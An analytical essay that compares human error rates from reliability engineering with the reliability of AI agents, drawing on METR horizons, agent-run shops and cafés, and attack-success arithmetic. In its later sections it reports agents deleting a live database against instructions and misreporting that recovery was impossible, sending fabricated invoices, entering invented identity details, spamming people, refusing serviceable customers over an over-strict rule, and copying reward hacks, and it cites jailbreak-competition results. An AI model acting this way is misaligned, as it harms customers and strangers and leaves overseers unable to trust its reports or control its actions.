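Engineers have estimated human error rates since the 1950s and 1960s, in a field called human reliability analysis. HPOG, which advises oil and gas companies, starts from the principle that any task has some chance of failure even under the best conditions. The premise that every step carries some risk of error therefore applies to people as well as AI agents.

Alan Swain presented the field's first formal method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), in 1962. An analyst splits a job into small actions, gives each a basic error rate, and adjusts that rate for working conditions, dependence between actions and the chance that an error will be caught and corrected. The early data came mainly from the assembly of nuclear weapons (Boring, 2012, *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*). Swain and Guttmann (1980) adapted the method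 to power plants in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. Skilled actions typically have an error rate between one in 1,000 and one in 100. Accidents are too rare to supply much data, so expert judgement fills many of the gaps.

A later method, HEART, sorts tasks into broad types and gives each type a basic error rate. The rates below come from *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART* (Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues, 2021), which applied the method to electrical maintenance. The last column shows how many tasks of each type a person would have a 50% chance of completing without an error, if errors were independent.

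| Type of task | Basic error rate | Tasks at 50 percent success |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, done fast, consequences unknown | 55 percent | fewer than 1 |
| Complex, needing much understanding and skill | 16 percent | 4 |
| Fairly simple, done fast or with little attention | 9 percent | 7 |
| Routine, well practised and quick | 2 percent | 34 |
| Changing a system's state by following a procedure, with some checking | 0.3 percent | 231 |
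| Very familiar, done by expert, motivated staff with time to correct errors | 0.04 percent | about 1,730 |
| Responding to a system that an automated supervisor interprets correctly | 0.002 percent | about 34,700 |

Someone who does 200 routine tasks a week at a 2 percent error rate will make about four errors and have less than a 2 percent chance of a flawless week. Employers hire people like this all the time, so they must rely on something other than flawless work.

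HEART then multiplies the basic rate for each condition that makes errors more likely:

error rate = basic rate × ((m₁ − 1)a₁ + 1) × ((m₂ − 1)a₂ + 1) × …

Here m is the condition's maximum multiplier and a is an expert's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how strongly the condition applies. Two of the largest multipliers are for having too little time to detect and correct errors, which multiplies the error rate by up to 11, and having no obvious way to reverse an action, which multiplies it by up to 8. If both apply fully, the error rate for following a procedure rises from 0.3 percent to 26 percent. HEART's low rates therefore already include some self-correction, as METR's horizons do, so it would be wrong to compare them with the accuracy of an agent that has not yet checked its work.

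These numbers are rough. For the very familiar task in the table, HEART's range runs from 0.008 to 0.9 percent, a factor of more than 100. In *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, Bell and Williams (2016) screened about 25,000 papers for evidence on the multipliers and found 180 with usable data. They kept 32 of the 38 multipliers and revised six, using their own judgement to handle outliers and estimate the worst case. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission write that many conventional human reliability methods lacked a strong basis in data, and that the uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect regulatory decisions.

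Researchers have counted human errors directly in some everyday work. In a 2018 study, Dhakal and colleagues recorded 168,000 volunteers copying sentences online. The volunteers pressed backspace or delete about six times per 100 keystrokes, and a little over 1 percent of characters were still wrong when they finished. In spreadsheet experiments collected by Raymond Panko, people typically made errors in a few percent of the cells they filled in. At a 3 percent error rate, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one error.

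A later version of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), reports that METR's own staff failed 13 of 249 attempts at the shortest tasks in its suite, which take seconds. That is about 5 percent, even though METR had dropped any task that more than one person failed.

In medicine, estimated and observed error rates can differ widely. For *Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk*, eight experienced nurses classified giving a patient a drug as a very familiar task, a HEART category with a basic error rate of one in 2,500. In a study published in 2002, Barker and colleagues had observers watch staff give 3,216 doses at 36 American hospitals and nursing facilities, and 19 percent of the doses involved an error. Many of these were only given at the wrong time, but about one dose in nine had some other error.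 HEART adjusts the basic rate upward for conditions such as interruptions, and the observers counted some deviations that a nurse might not call errors. Still, a gap this large is a reason to distrust any single "human error rate" that is compared with an agent's.

### What people catch and what they miss

Psychologists distinguish slips from mistakes. A slip is a good plan carried out wrongly, such as pressing the wrong key. A mistake is a wrong plan, which the person may carry out perfectly. People notice slips more easily because the result differs from what they intended, whereas after a mistake everything can look right to the person who made it.

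In 1984, David Woods analysed how experienced nuclear plant crews handled simulated emergencies. The crews caught about half of their errors in carrying out actions but none of their errors in diagnosing the state of the plant, which came to light only when someone from outside the crew looked at the situation. Similarly, agents correct errors that produce an error message much more readily than errors that come from misunderstanding the task.

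Extra reviewers help, but less than they would if their checks were independent. In a 1999 experiment, Panko asked students to look for errors he had planted in a spreadsheet. Students working alone found 63 percent of them, and groups of three found 83 percent. If each person had an independent 63 percent chance of finding each error, three people would have found 95 percent. Some errors are harder to see, so reviewers tend to miss the same ones.

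THERP has formulas for this. Suppose a checker who worked independently would miss an error with probability N. When the checker depends on the person who did the work, for instance by trusting them or reading the same faulty instructions, the chance of missing the error rises to

(1 + 19N)/20 with low dependence

(1 + 6N)/7 with moderate dependence

(1 + N)/2 with high dependence

and to 1 with complete dependence. A checker who would miss 10 percent of errors independently misses 15, 23 or 55 percent at the three intermediate levels. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recommend similar caution in a first estimate. Two independent failures with a 10 percent chance each would happen together 1 percent of the time, but analysts should assume at least 5 percent for any combination of human failures in a sequence.

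The share of errors an institution catches also depends on when they happen. A 1995 study by Bates and colleagues examined medication errors at two Boston hospitals. Staff intercepted 48 percent of the errors doctors made when ordering a drug, because a pharmacist and a nurse still had to handle the order. They intercepted none of the errors made when giving the drug to the patient, when nobody was left to check.

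Kelly and Boring write in their course that people err often, that most errors have no consequences, and that people, their colleagues or safety systems catch many of the rest. But the course includes counts from 37 incidents at nuclear plants in which these defences failed. Latent errors, which go unnoticed until something sets them off, outnumbered the errors that triggered the incidents by about five to one. Most came from design, maintenance, procedures and management. In 15 cases, the plant had failed to fix a deficiency it already knew about. Institutions can therefore accumulate errors too, but the share of all errors that institutions catch can't be estimated from these counts, because analysts chose the incidents for being serious.

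### The human curve in METR's data

METR's data allow a more direct comparison, because people and agents attempted the same tasks. The people succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. As Ord noted in 2025, they still succeeded more than 20 percent of the time at 12 hours. With a constant hazard rate, 12 hours would be eight half-lives, and only 0.4 percent of attempts would succeed. (Ord's paper gives 6.25 percent, but it halves the success rate each time the length doubles, when a constant hazard rate would square it. The corrected figure makes the contrast stronger.)

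Hamilton (2026) estimated a Weibull shape parameter of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. A lower value means the hazard rate falls faster as tasks get longer. The table shows the effect for four workers who all have a 50 percent horizon of 1.5 hours.

| Shape parameter | Success on a 1-minute task | Success on a 12-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard rate) | 99 percent | 0.4 percent |
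| 0.9 | 99 percent | 1 percent |
| 0.6 | 95 percent | 9 percent |
| 0.37 (people) | 88 percent | 22 percent |

Better recovery would explain the human figure. A programmer who misunderstands a file in the first ten minutes may discover the mistake an hour later, when something else doesn't work, and correct it. Someone who has worked on a project for six hours has probably corrected most early misunderstandings and knows where the difficult parts are, so they are less likely to fail in the seventh hour than in the first. Hamilton suggests that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, whereas models keep a higher rate of random failure throughout.

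If this is right, making models larger may not close the gap. In Hamilton's fits from February 2026, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had about the same overall hazard rate as people, but the difference in shape remained.

### Why the curve is weak evidence of better recovery

The human curve combines the results of many people, while each agent's curve comes from one model. Ord pointed out that this alone could flatten the human curve. Suppose 40 percent of attempts come from experts with a half-life of 14 hours and 60 percent from people with a half-life of 40 minutes, with everyone having a constant hazard rate and nobody correcting errors. The group would succeed about 50 percent of the time on 1.5-hour tasks and 22 percent on 12-hour tasks, almost exactly matching METR's human results, because those still working after a few hours would nearly all be experts. Mixing easy and hard tasks has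 the same flattening effect, but it affects the agents' curves too.

Many of the human failures are also weak evidence of how often people make errors. METR paid people for up to eight hours on a task, so Kwa and colleagues expected a horizon of around eight hours. The result was 1.5 hours, which they consider artificially low. METR gave bonuses for success and for finishing faster than others, which made it worthwhile to guess quickly or to give up on a hard task and move to one that would pay better. Other people lacked the expertise, or stopped for unclear reasons, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted.

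These problems bias the human curve in different directions. If people gave up mostly on long tasks, METR's data understate how well a determined person does on them, and the true curve is even flatter. If people with the wrong expertise failed tasks of every length, the data understate human success on short tasks, and the true curve is steeper.

When calculating a task's length, METR also excludes attempts that people gave up on, but it counts a run as a failure if an agent gives up. The difference matters because 16 of the 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 that Kwa and colleagues examined ended when the agent abandoned the task too early.

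Leaving out failed attempts also makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Only 286 of about 460 human attempts in the HCAST collection were usable successes, and on longer tasks people often failed more than half the time. This distorts the horizons of both people and agents, but it is less likely to explain the difference in shape between their curves, because both curves use the same task lengths.

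Analyses also disagree about whether the difference exists for the newest models. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, uses METR's logistic curve, which gives people a 22 percent chance of success at 16 hours. Together with the 1.5-hour horizon, this implies a human slope of about 0.53, close to the 0.6 that fits Claude Opus 4.6. An addendum concludes that Claude Opus 4.5 already roughly matched the human slope. Hamilton's Weibull fits still showed a clear gap for that model, so the answer depends on the choice of curve, which the data can't determine.

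The post proposes measuring agents by the longest task on which they are still more reliable than the people METR tested. By this measure, GPT-5 had a horizon of 4.5 hours, about twice its 50 percent horizon, and horizons had doubled every 1.9 months. But when the human and agent reliability curves have nearly the same slope, a tiny change in either greatly shifts the point where they cross. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If well-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, its horizon would be 36 minutes. The post warns against taking the larger figure literally and calls for better human data.

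The same human curve predicts that people would succeed at only about 3 percent of one-month tasks. That may be right for strangers working alone on very hard problems, but it is plainly wrong for ordinary month-long work projects, which employees finish all the time.

### A person, an employee or an organisation

METR's human data describe a skilled person working on an unfamiliar project, with no colleague to ask and no one to review the result. This is the closest human equivalent of an unsupervised agent, and people in that position also fail often. On METR's fitted curves, Opus 4.6 has a predicted success rate of 46 percent on 16-hour tasks, compared with 22 percent for these people. If failing half of their long tasks is a reason to reject unsupervised agents, it is equally a reason not to give such tasks to a lone contractor whose work no one will check.

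Employees who work for years have managers, colleagues and customers who catch some of their errors. Suppose a bookkeeper makes 200 errors a year and catches 60 percent of them, leaving 80. A colleague catches 60 percent of those, leaving 32, and customers and auditors catch three-quarters of the rest, leaving eight. An agent that makes half as many errors and catches the same share of them, but has nobody else to check its work, would leave 40, five times as many as the bookkeeper.

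The right comparison depends on which checks will stay in place. If an agent takes over a programmer's job and the team still reviews every change, the agent should be compared with a supervised employee, and the supervisor's time matters as well as the error rate. METR points out that an agent needing half as many interventions may not save half the work, because its remaining failures are probably more complicated and take longer to sort out.

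If agents also take over reviewing, auditing and handling customer complaints, they should be compared with an organisation. This is a much higher standard, because a firm can survive the bad judgement, illness or resignation of any one employee. It also applies to claims that agents could run a business or research programme for years without people. A group of agents could meet it by checking one another, but only if their checks are independent enough to catch errors the first agent missed.

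The fair comparison for a single agent doing a single job alone is a person working alone. Employees' long careers are not evidence that the agent will cope, because those employees relied on help that the agent won't have.

### Where the analogy breaks

Employees differ in training, experience and temperament, but copies of one model do not. Suppose each of 100 clerks has an independent 1 percent chance of misreading a new tax rule. On average, one clerk will misread it, and the other 99 could notice the error. If 100 copies of an agent share a single 1 percent chance of misreading the rule, the expected number of misreadings is still one, but there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 are wrong at once. A copy that checks another copy's work can approach what THERP calls complete dependence, where the check catches nothing. This uniformity also makes a known flaw easier to fix, because one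 correction can reach every copy, while a firm has to retrain its clerks one by one.

People's errors also have different causes from agents' errors. Bell and Williams estimate that human reliability falls by about 20 percent for every 24 hours without sleep, and that people are about 2.4 times as likely to err at three in the morning as at four in the afternoon. An agent doesn't need sleep, but its errors may increase as its context fills up. Shift changes and days off don't prevent this, but starting a fresh agent can.

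People and agents also accumulate experience differently. When METR gave outside contractors real problems from one of its own software projects, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Much of an employee's reliability comes from this kind of familiarity, including the memory of what went wrong last time. An agent that starts each run with only written notes is in some ways like a new employee every time, although it can read those notes far faster than a person could.

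Speed also weakens the checks that work for people. If an agent makes errors at the same rate per task as an employee but works ten times as fast, it makes ten times as many errors a day. A supervisor who has time to check all of the employee's work can check only a tenth of the agent's. An employee who misunderstands an instruction may have sent 20 wrong invoices by the time a colleague notices a few hours later, while an agent that makes the same mistake may have sent 200.

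## How much reliability continued operation needs

In a long proof, one unrepaired error ruins the whole run, but most of the work in a shop, a help desk or an accounts office can continue despite such errors. These operations can go wrong every week and carry on for years if each error wastes only time or money. For example, an accounts office with two hundred wrong invoices has a bad week but still opens on Monday. The operation ends when the agent makes a fatal error, after which it can't continue or recover, whatever it does next.

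### Failures, repairs and availability

Engineers describe equipment that breaks down and returns to service with two averages. The mean time between failures, M, is the average running time from one repair to the next failure. The mean repair time, R, is how long it takes to get the system working again. The share of time the system works is its availability:

availability = M / (M + R)

A system that fails every 40 hours of running and takes two hours to recover is available 40/42 of the time, or 95 percent. Recovery time has to include the hours before anyone notices the failure. If noticing takes a day, recovery time is 26 hours instead of two, and availability drops to 61 percent.

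Now let a share f of failures be fatal, with the same chance each time. The system goes through 1/f failures on average, counting the last one, which it doesn't survive. So

average life = M/f + R(1/f − 1)

If one failure in 100 is fatal, that is 100 × 40 + 99 × 2 = 4,198 hours, or 25 weeks of round-the-clock operation.

If failures come at a constant rate, this system will almost certainly not run for 400 hours without one, since the chance is e^−10, or about one in 22,000. But its chance of still being in operation after 400 hours is 91 percent.

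Lifetimes would vary widely around the average. Half of such systems would have a fatal failure within about 2,900 hours, or four months, and only 12 percent would last a year. To last that long, a system would have to recover from about 209 failures. The table shows how rare fatal failures must be.

| Chance of lasting a year | Largest tolerable share of fatal failures |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1 in 300 |
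| 90 percent | 1 in 2,000 |
| 99 percent | 1 in 21,000 |

If every error were fatal, an agent would need to average 83,000 hours, or nine and a half years, between errors to have a 90 percent chance of lasting a year.

### Why a time horizon can't supply the 40 hours

METR's time horizons measure the difficulty of tasks, not running time, so a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours doesn't mean that the agent fails every 40 hours. Chen and colleagues use "autonomy time" as another name for a time horizon, which makes the two easy to confuse.

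Suppose an agent with that horizon works ten times as fast as a person. It spends four hours on each 40-hour task and fails half of them, so it fails a task every eight hours on average. It fails only about a quarter of ten-hour tasks, but it finishes one an hour, so it fails one every four hours on average. Both intervals are much shorter than 40 hours, and the agent fails more often per hour on the easier tasks.

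Chen and colleagues define a task as a desired end state with a criterion for checking that the agent has reached it. Running a café doesn't fit this definition because it has no end state. The time between failures and the share of failures that are fatal therefore have to come from records of the operation itself.

### Error rate and fatal share

The average running time before a fatal error is M/f, where M is the average time between errors and f is the fraction of errors that are fatal. Halving the error rate therefore has the same effect as halving the fatal fraction. An agent that errs every four hours, with one error in 1,000 fatal, runs for 4,000 hours on average, as does an agent that errs every 400 hours, with one error in ten fatal.

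But the fatal share is often much easier to change. Lowering the error rate usually takes a better model, while a backup, a spending limit or a saved checkpoint can make errors less damaging with the model the employer already has. The fatal share can also rise quickly, for example if an employer impressed by a new, more accurate agent gives it the password to the live database. If errors become half as frequent but the fatal share rises from one in 100 to one in ten, the average life in the example drops from 4,198 hours to 818.

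### What makes an error fatal

Some errors are fatal because nobody can undo them. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor, after he had told it to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't bring the data back, but he tried one and it worked. Early in 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs online data courses, was using Claude Code to manage his servers when it ran a command that deleted the courses' database, two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a surviving copy and restored it about a day later. Neither deletion was fatal, but people recovered the data, not the agents, and it might have stayed lost in the first case if Lemkin had believed what Replit's agent told him.

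An agent can also lose the money or access it needs to continue. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes an agent that ran a vending machine in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom until reporters talked it into giving away all the stock. According to Futurism, the agent started with $1,000, also bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went bankrupt.

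Other errors end an operation because they make someone want to stop it. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the company gave seven agents $300 each, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them so many messages that one recipient complained in public. Qwen 3.8 sent so much email that its providers blocked it. It then switched to invoices and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. The agent could recover from losing email, but the false invoices were far more likely to get it shut down. After 72 hours the seven businesses had no revenue. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices and disabled the accounts.

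An operator can lose patience with an agent even if it does nothing scandalous. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier test in which an agent took over a small iPhone app that was already on sale. The agent made some good changes to the code, spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers, and gained five users and no new revenue. Its owners were impressed by its engineering, but not enough to let it run for more than 24 hours.

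The formula for average life is too simple because it treats each error as independent, when errors gradually use up patience and money. For example, a business might have $5,000 in reserve and make an error that costs $100 every 42 hours. No single error would close it, but after 50 of them, or about three months, the money is gone. To stay open indefinitely, the business has to earn about $57 a day before counting the cost of its errors.

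### A simulated year

The podcast Latent Space reported that Claude tried to call the FBI over a $2 daily charge in one of the derailed runs of Vending-Bench, a 2025 vending-machine simulation.

The successor, *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder in several ways. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers overcharge or go out of business, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. Andon Labs, the San Francisco start-up behind the benchmark, tests agents by having them run businesses. It ends a run early only if the agent goes broke and fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

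By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average closing balance over five runs, $15,515, and Claude Opus 5 was second with $11,182. The top models generally worked at a steady rate all year and showed no sign of getting worse.

The ten leading models also seem to have avoided bankruptcy altogether. If one of a model's five runs had ended with nothing, the margin reported around its average would be at least 22 percent of that average, and none of the ten has a margin above 19 percent. Together, their runs cover 50 simulated years, apparently without a fatal error. The true risk could still be as high as 6 percent a year at the 95 percent confidence level, and these are the best ten of more than 60 models.

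The same agents are far from making the best decisions. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000 in the year, four times Astra's result. So an agent can do a job much worse than a skilled person and still keep operating for a year. The simulation is forgiving in one respect, though, because only running out of money can close the business. No email provider can block the agent, and no regulator can fine it.

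### Real shops

Anthropic and Andon Labs began running a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025, with a Claude agent as shopkeeper. After the first phase, Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire the agent, which had made too many mistakes. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers a second phase, which lasted months and used newer models and better tools. Weeks with a negative profit margin mostly disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

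One of the most useful changes Anthropic made was a procedure requiring the shopkeeper to look up prices and delivery times before it answered a request. Previously, it had made hasty promises. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped much less. It approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and it shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots, as one would expect since both used the same underlying model. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" through the night, which wasted tokens but did the shop no lasting harm.

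Other errors might have had serious consequences, but in each case someone stepped in first. Both agents were ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper tried to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. It also announced that a member of staff was the new chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take back control.

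Andon Labs has since moved on to premises open to the public. A Gemini agent called Mona has managed a café in Stockholm since mid-April 2026. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. It was much worse at day-to-day ordering. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins, and on some days it ordered bread too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. An Andon Labs employee blamed the agent's limited context, because it forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of it. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and then suggested cooking them in an oven, where they would probably have exploded.

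None of these errors closed the café, but together they were expensive. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported in May that the café had taken in more than $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left of its $21,000 budget. Andon Labs hoped that set-up costs explained most of the spending. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost as much as the café took in, or more. Sales that low can hardly cover the baristas' wages. The café's seven months in business are therefore better evidence of Andon Labs' willingness to pay than of the agent's ability to keep a café open.

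Luna, the AI agent that manages Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, wrote an attendance policy and then forgot it. The error was easy to repair, but Luna didn't notice it until someone reminded it of the policy. By the time it recommended dismissing one employee, that person had been late for 17 of 23 shifts (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

### Three days with the newest models

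The most recent test gave agents more freedom for less time. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 15 online businesses that agents invented and ran, each of which lost between $18 and $503. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on 30 November, with $1,000 per business. In 77 hours, the businesses made 12 sales and lost a total of $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models.

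No business ran out of money, but at the average rate of loss, $1,000 would last about 18 days. Three days is too short to judge a new business, and some of the money went to advertising that might have led to sales later. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales. About 1.7 percent of its advertising clicks led to a purchase, compared with about 4 percent for businesses run by people.

Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, because it sold nothing and spent little. It interpreted a 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away customers it could have served. Several of Bottleneck Labs' agents were even more passive, and one, Muse, chose to sleep for more than 40 hours straight. An idle agent makes few errors and is unlikely to make a fatal one, so survival is a useful measure only alongside the amount of work done.

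Neon took more risks. It twice entered invented birth dates on registration forms and promised customers things it didn't have. Neither error stopped it from operating during the 77 hours. But a false identity on a bank or payment form can go unnoticed for months and then cause a business to lose its account, so short tests will tend to miss fatal errors of this kind.

### Software projects

Teams of agents have done better at long programming projects. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler had about 100,000 lines and could compile the Linux kernel. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions, and whenever one ended, a simple loop started another, so no single run had to last long. One agent accidentally shut down the program that kept its own loop going, which stopped that agent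 but not the project.

Programming suits this approach because version control keeps every earlier state of the code, so almost any error can be undone. The agents on the compiler often broke old features as they added new ones, but they could return to an earlier version. Cursor, a maker of coding tools, reported in January 2026 that hundreds of agents had worked on a web browser for close to a week and written more than a million lines of code. It said the agents still needed periodic fresh starts to stop them drifting. A team of agents can evidently keep working for a week, but the result may not work. Programmers who tried the published code found that it didn't compile at first.

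### How much people did

Almost all of these operations depended on people for more than their physical work.

| Operation | Length | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office shops | months | approved purchases, stocked shelves, sorted out trouble with customers | few loss-making weeks by the end |
| Stockholm café | about seven months | made and served the food, told the agent about bad orders | unprofitable |
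| San Francisco store | over three months | staffed the shop, advised the agent, reviewed and carried out a dismissal | losing money |
| 15 online businesses | 77 hours | completed some tasks the agents handed over | all lost money |
| Seven businesses at Bottleneck Labs | 72 hours | cancelled invoices and disabled accounts afterwards | no revenue |
| C compiler | two weeks | wrote tests, adjusted the agents' setup | a working compiler with gaps |

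The longest operations had the most help, and the businesses that agents ran with little help lasted about three days.

Descriptions of these projects often make the agents sound more independent than they were. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the original idea as a business with no human input, but Anthropic deliberately never gave the shopkeeper a way to pay, so that it had to check with a person before buying anything. *Safety Report August 2025* (Andon Labs, 2025) states that agents made all the business decisions at the company's seven vending machines, but that Andon Labs staff might help with ordering and restocking when an agent asked. The test with 15 online businesses officially allowed no human help, but Faisal reports that Astra asked for it 21 times and that Neon completed tasks the other models passed to a human.

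The agents wrote the compiler's code, but Carlini arranged how their errors would be detected. This human support is easy to overlook because most of it went into the setup. He wrote the tests that showed whether the code worked and improved them when the agents went wrong. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug in the Linux kernel, he had them compare their results with those of an existing compiler, which let them work on different faults in parallel.

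The agent that runs Andon Market, a San Francisco store, reports in its post *On Running a Real Business* that it makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. It asks a "Board" of people when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, adds that agents have difficulty acting without direct prompts. An agent could make 98 percent of its decisions alone and still depend entirely on people if the other 2 percent include most of the potentially fatal ones.

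This makes a long record of supervised operation hard to interpret. The system described earlier fails every 40 hours, takes two hours to recover and lasts 4,200 hours on average. It might last that long only because people catch 19 out of every 20 errors that would otherwise be fatal. If so, without them one failure in five would be fatal, and the system would last an average of 208 hours, less than nine days, with the same error rate. Anthropic acknowledges that its agents needed "a great deal of human support", but it doesn't count the interventions, so nobody can work out how long its shops would have lasted without them.

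## Harmful outcomes that need only one success among many attempts

An agent that is too unreliable to work unsupervised can still cause harm if the harm takes only one success. For example, an agent that succeeds on one attempt in a hundred can't run a shop or finish a long proof, but it may be good enough for someone trying to break into a company's network, because one break-in can do the damage no matter how many attempts failed before it.

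### One success in many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

which is pass@k applied to a harmful task. A 1 percent chance per attempt becomes 63 percent over 100 attempts and 95 percent over 300.

| Chance per attempt | Attempts for a 50 percent chance of success | Attempts for a 95 percent chance |
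|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 7 | 29 |
| 1 percent | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.01 percent | 6,932 | 29,956 |

This is the arithmetic of the compounding argument, with break-ins in place of errors.

Failures are also less of a problem for an intruder than for an employer. If an agent writes one good report in 100, its employer has to read them all to find it. An intruder usually knows at once whether a stolen password works.

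### Attempts that share a flaw

Repeated attempts by the same agent often fail for the same reason. Suppose an agent trying to break into companies has a 10 percent chance per attempt against one company in ten, and no chance against the others. Its average success rate is 1 percent. If it makes 100 attempts on one company picked at random, its chance of getting in is about 10 percent, and further attempts add almost nothing. The chance would be 63 percent if each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success.

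OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports results from SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9 percent of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7 percent within four. If the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have solved 96 percent within four.

Human attackers' successes cluster too. The security company Gray Swan runs competitions in which people try to make AI models break their safety rules, and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In the November 2026 competition, 2.8 percent of 5.7 million messages worked. At that rate, a participant who sent 100 independent messages would have a 94 percent chance of at least one success, and participants sent more than 1,200 each on average. Yet only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded even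 once. Some of the others may have sent only a few messages, but differences in skill probably explain part of the gap.

This clustering protects a single target better than it protects potential victims as a group. If the agent in the example makes one attempt on each of 100 randomly chosen companies, its chance of getting into at least one is back to 63 percent. Changing targets doesn't help if the agent lacks a necessary skill, but a newer model may have it. GPT-6 Astra solved 88 percent of the SRE-Bench tasks in one attempt and 99.2 percent within four.

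One agent's attempt, even a failed one, can also lead other agents to try if they see it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

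### Whether success or discovery comes first

Most attackers don't get unlimited attempts, because someone may notice them and block their access. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, ends the series with probability d because a defender steps in, and otherwise changes nothing. Let W be the chance that success comes first. Either the next attempt succeeds, or nothing changes and the attacker is back where it started, so

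W = s + (1 − s − d)W

which gives

W = s / (s + d)

If s is 1 percent and d is 5 percent, success comes first about 17 percent of the time. If d is only 0.1 percent, success comes first about 91 percent of the time.

Preventing success by detection alone is hard. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of working (s), defenders would have to stop the attacker on 99 percent of attempts to hold the chance that the attacker ever succeeds (W) to 1 percent. If they first made each attempt ten times less likely to work, stopping the attacker on about 10 percent of attempts would be enough.

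Speed favours the attacker because the time defenders need to react often doesn't depend on how many attempts the attacker makes. Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, and defenders have a 5 percent chance of stopping the attacker in any given hour. An attacker who makes one attempt an hour succeeds before being stopped 17 percent of the time. An equally skilled attacker who makes 50 attempts an hour has only about a 0.1 percent chance of being stopped per attempt, and so succeeds about 91 percent of the time.

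*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen this increase since September. The agency said on 24 November that AI was making attackers faster and more persistent, and letting them work at larger scale and lower cost. It also said that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. In the race model, this means more attempts at roughly the same s.

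Failed attempts can help defenders, though, by showing them what to fix. Suppose the fixes after each failure make the next attempt 5 percent less likely to work. An attacker who starts with a 1 percent chance then has only an 18 percent chance of ever succeeding, even with unlimited attempts and no risk of being stopped. This is the effect of a hazard rate that keeps falling quickly, where the event is the attacker's success.

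How much a warning helps depends on who receives it. If ten attackers work separately, and each has a 17 percent chance of succeeding before someone stops it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 84 percent. But if the first failed attack leads a software company to fix the flaw for all its customers, the other nine can no longer succeed.

AI also helps defenders find flaws before anyone attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that by early November, major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Officials had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found. But a fix protects only those who install it, and the attacks the NCSC described three weeks later relied on familiar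 weaknesses.

### Harm that nobody set out to cause

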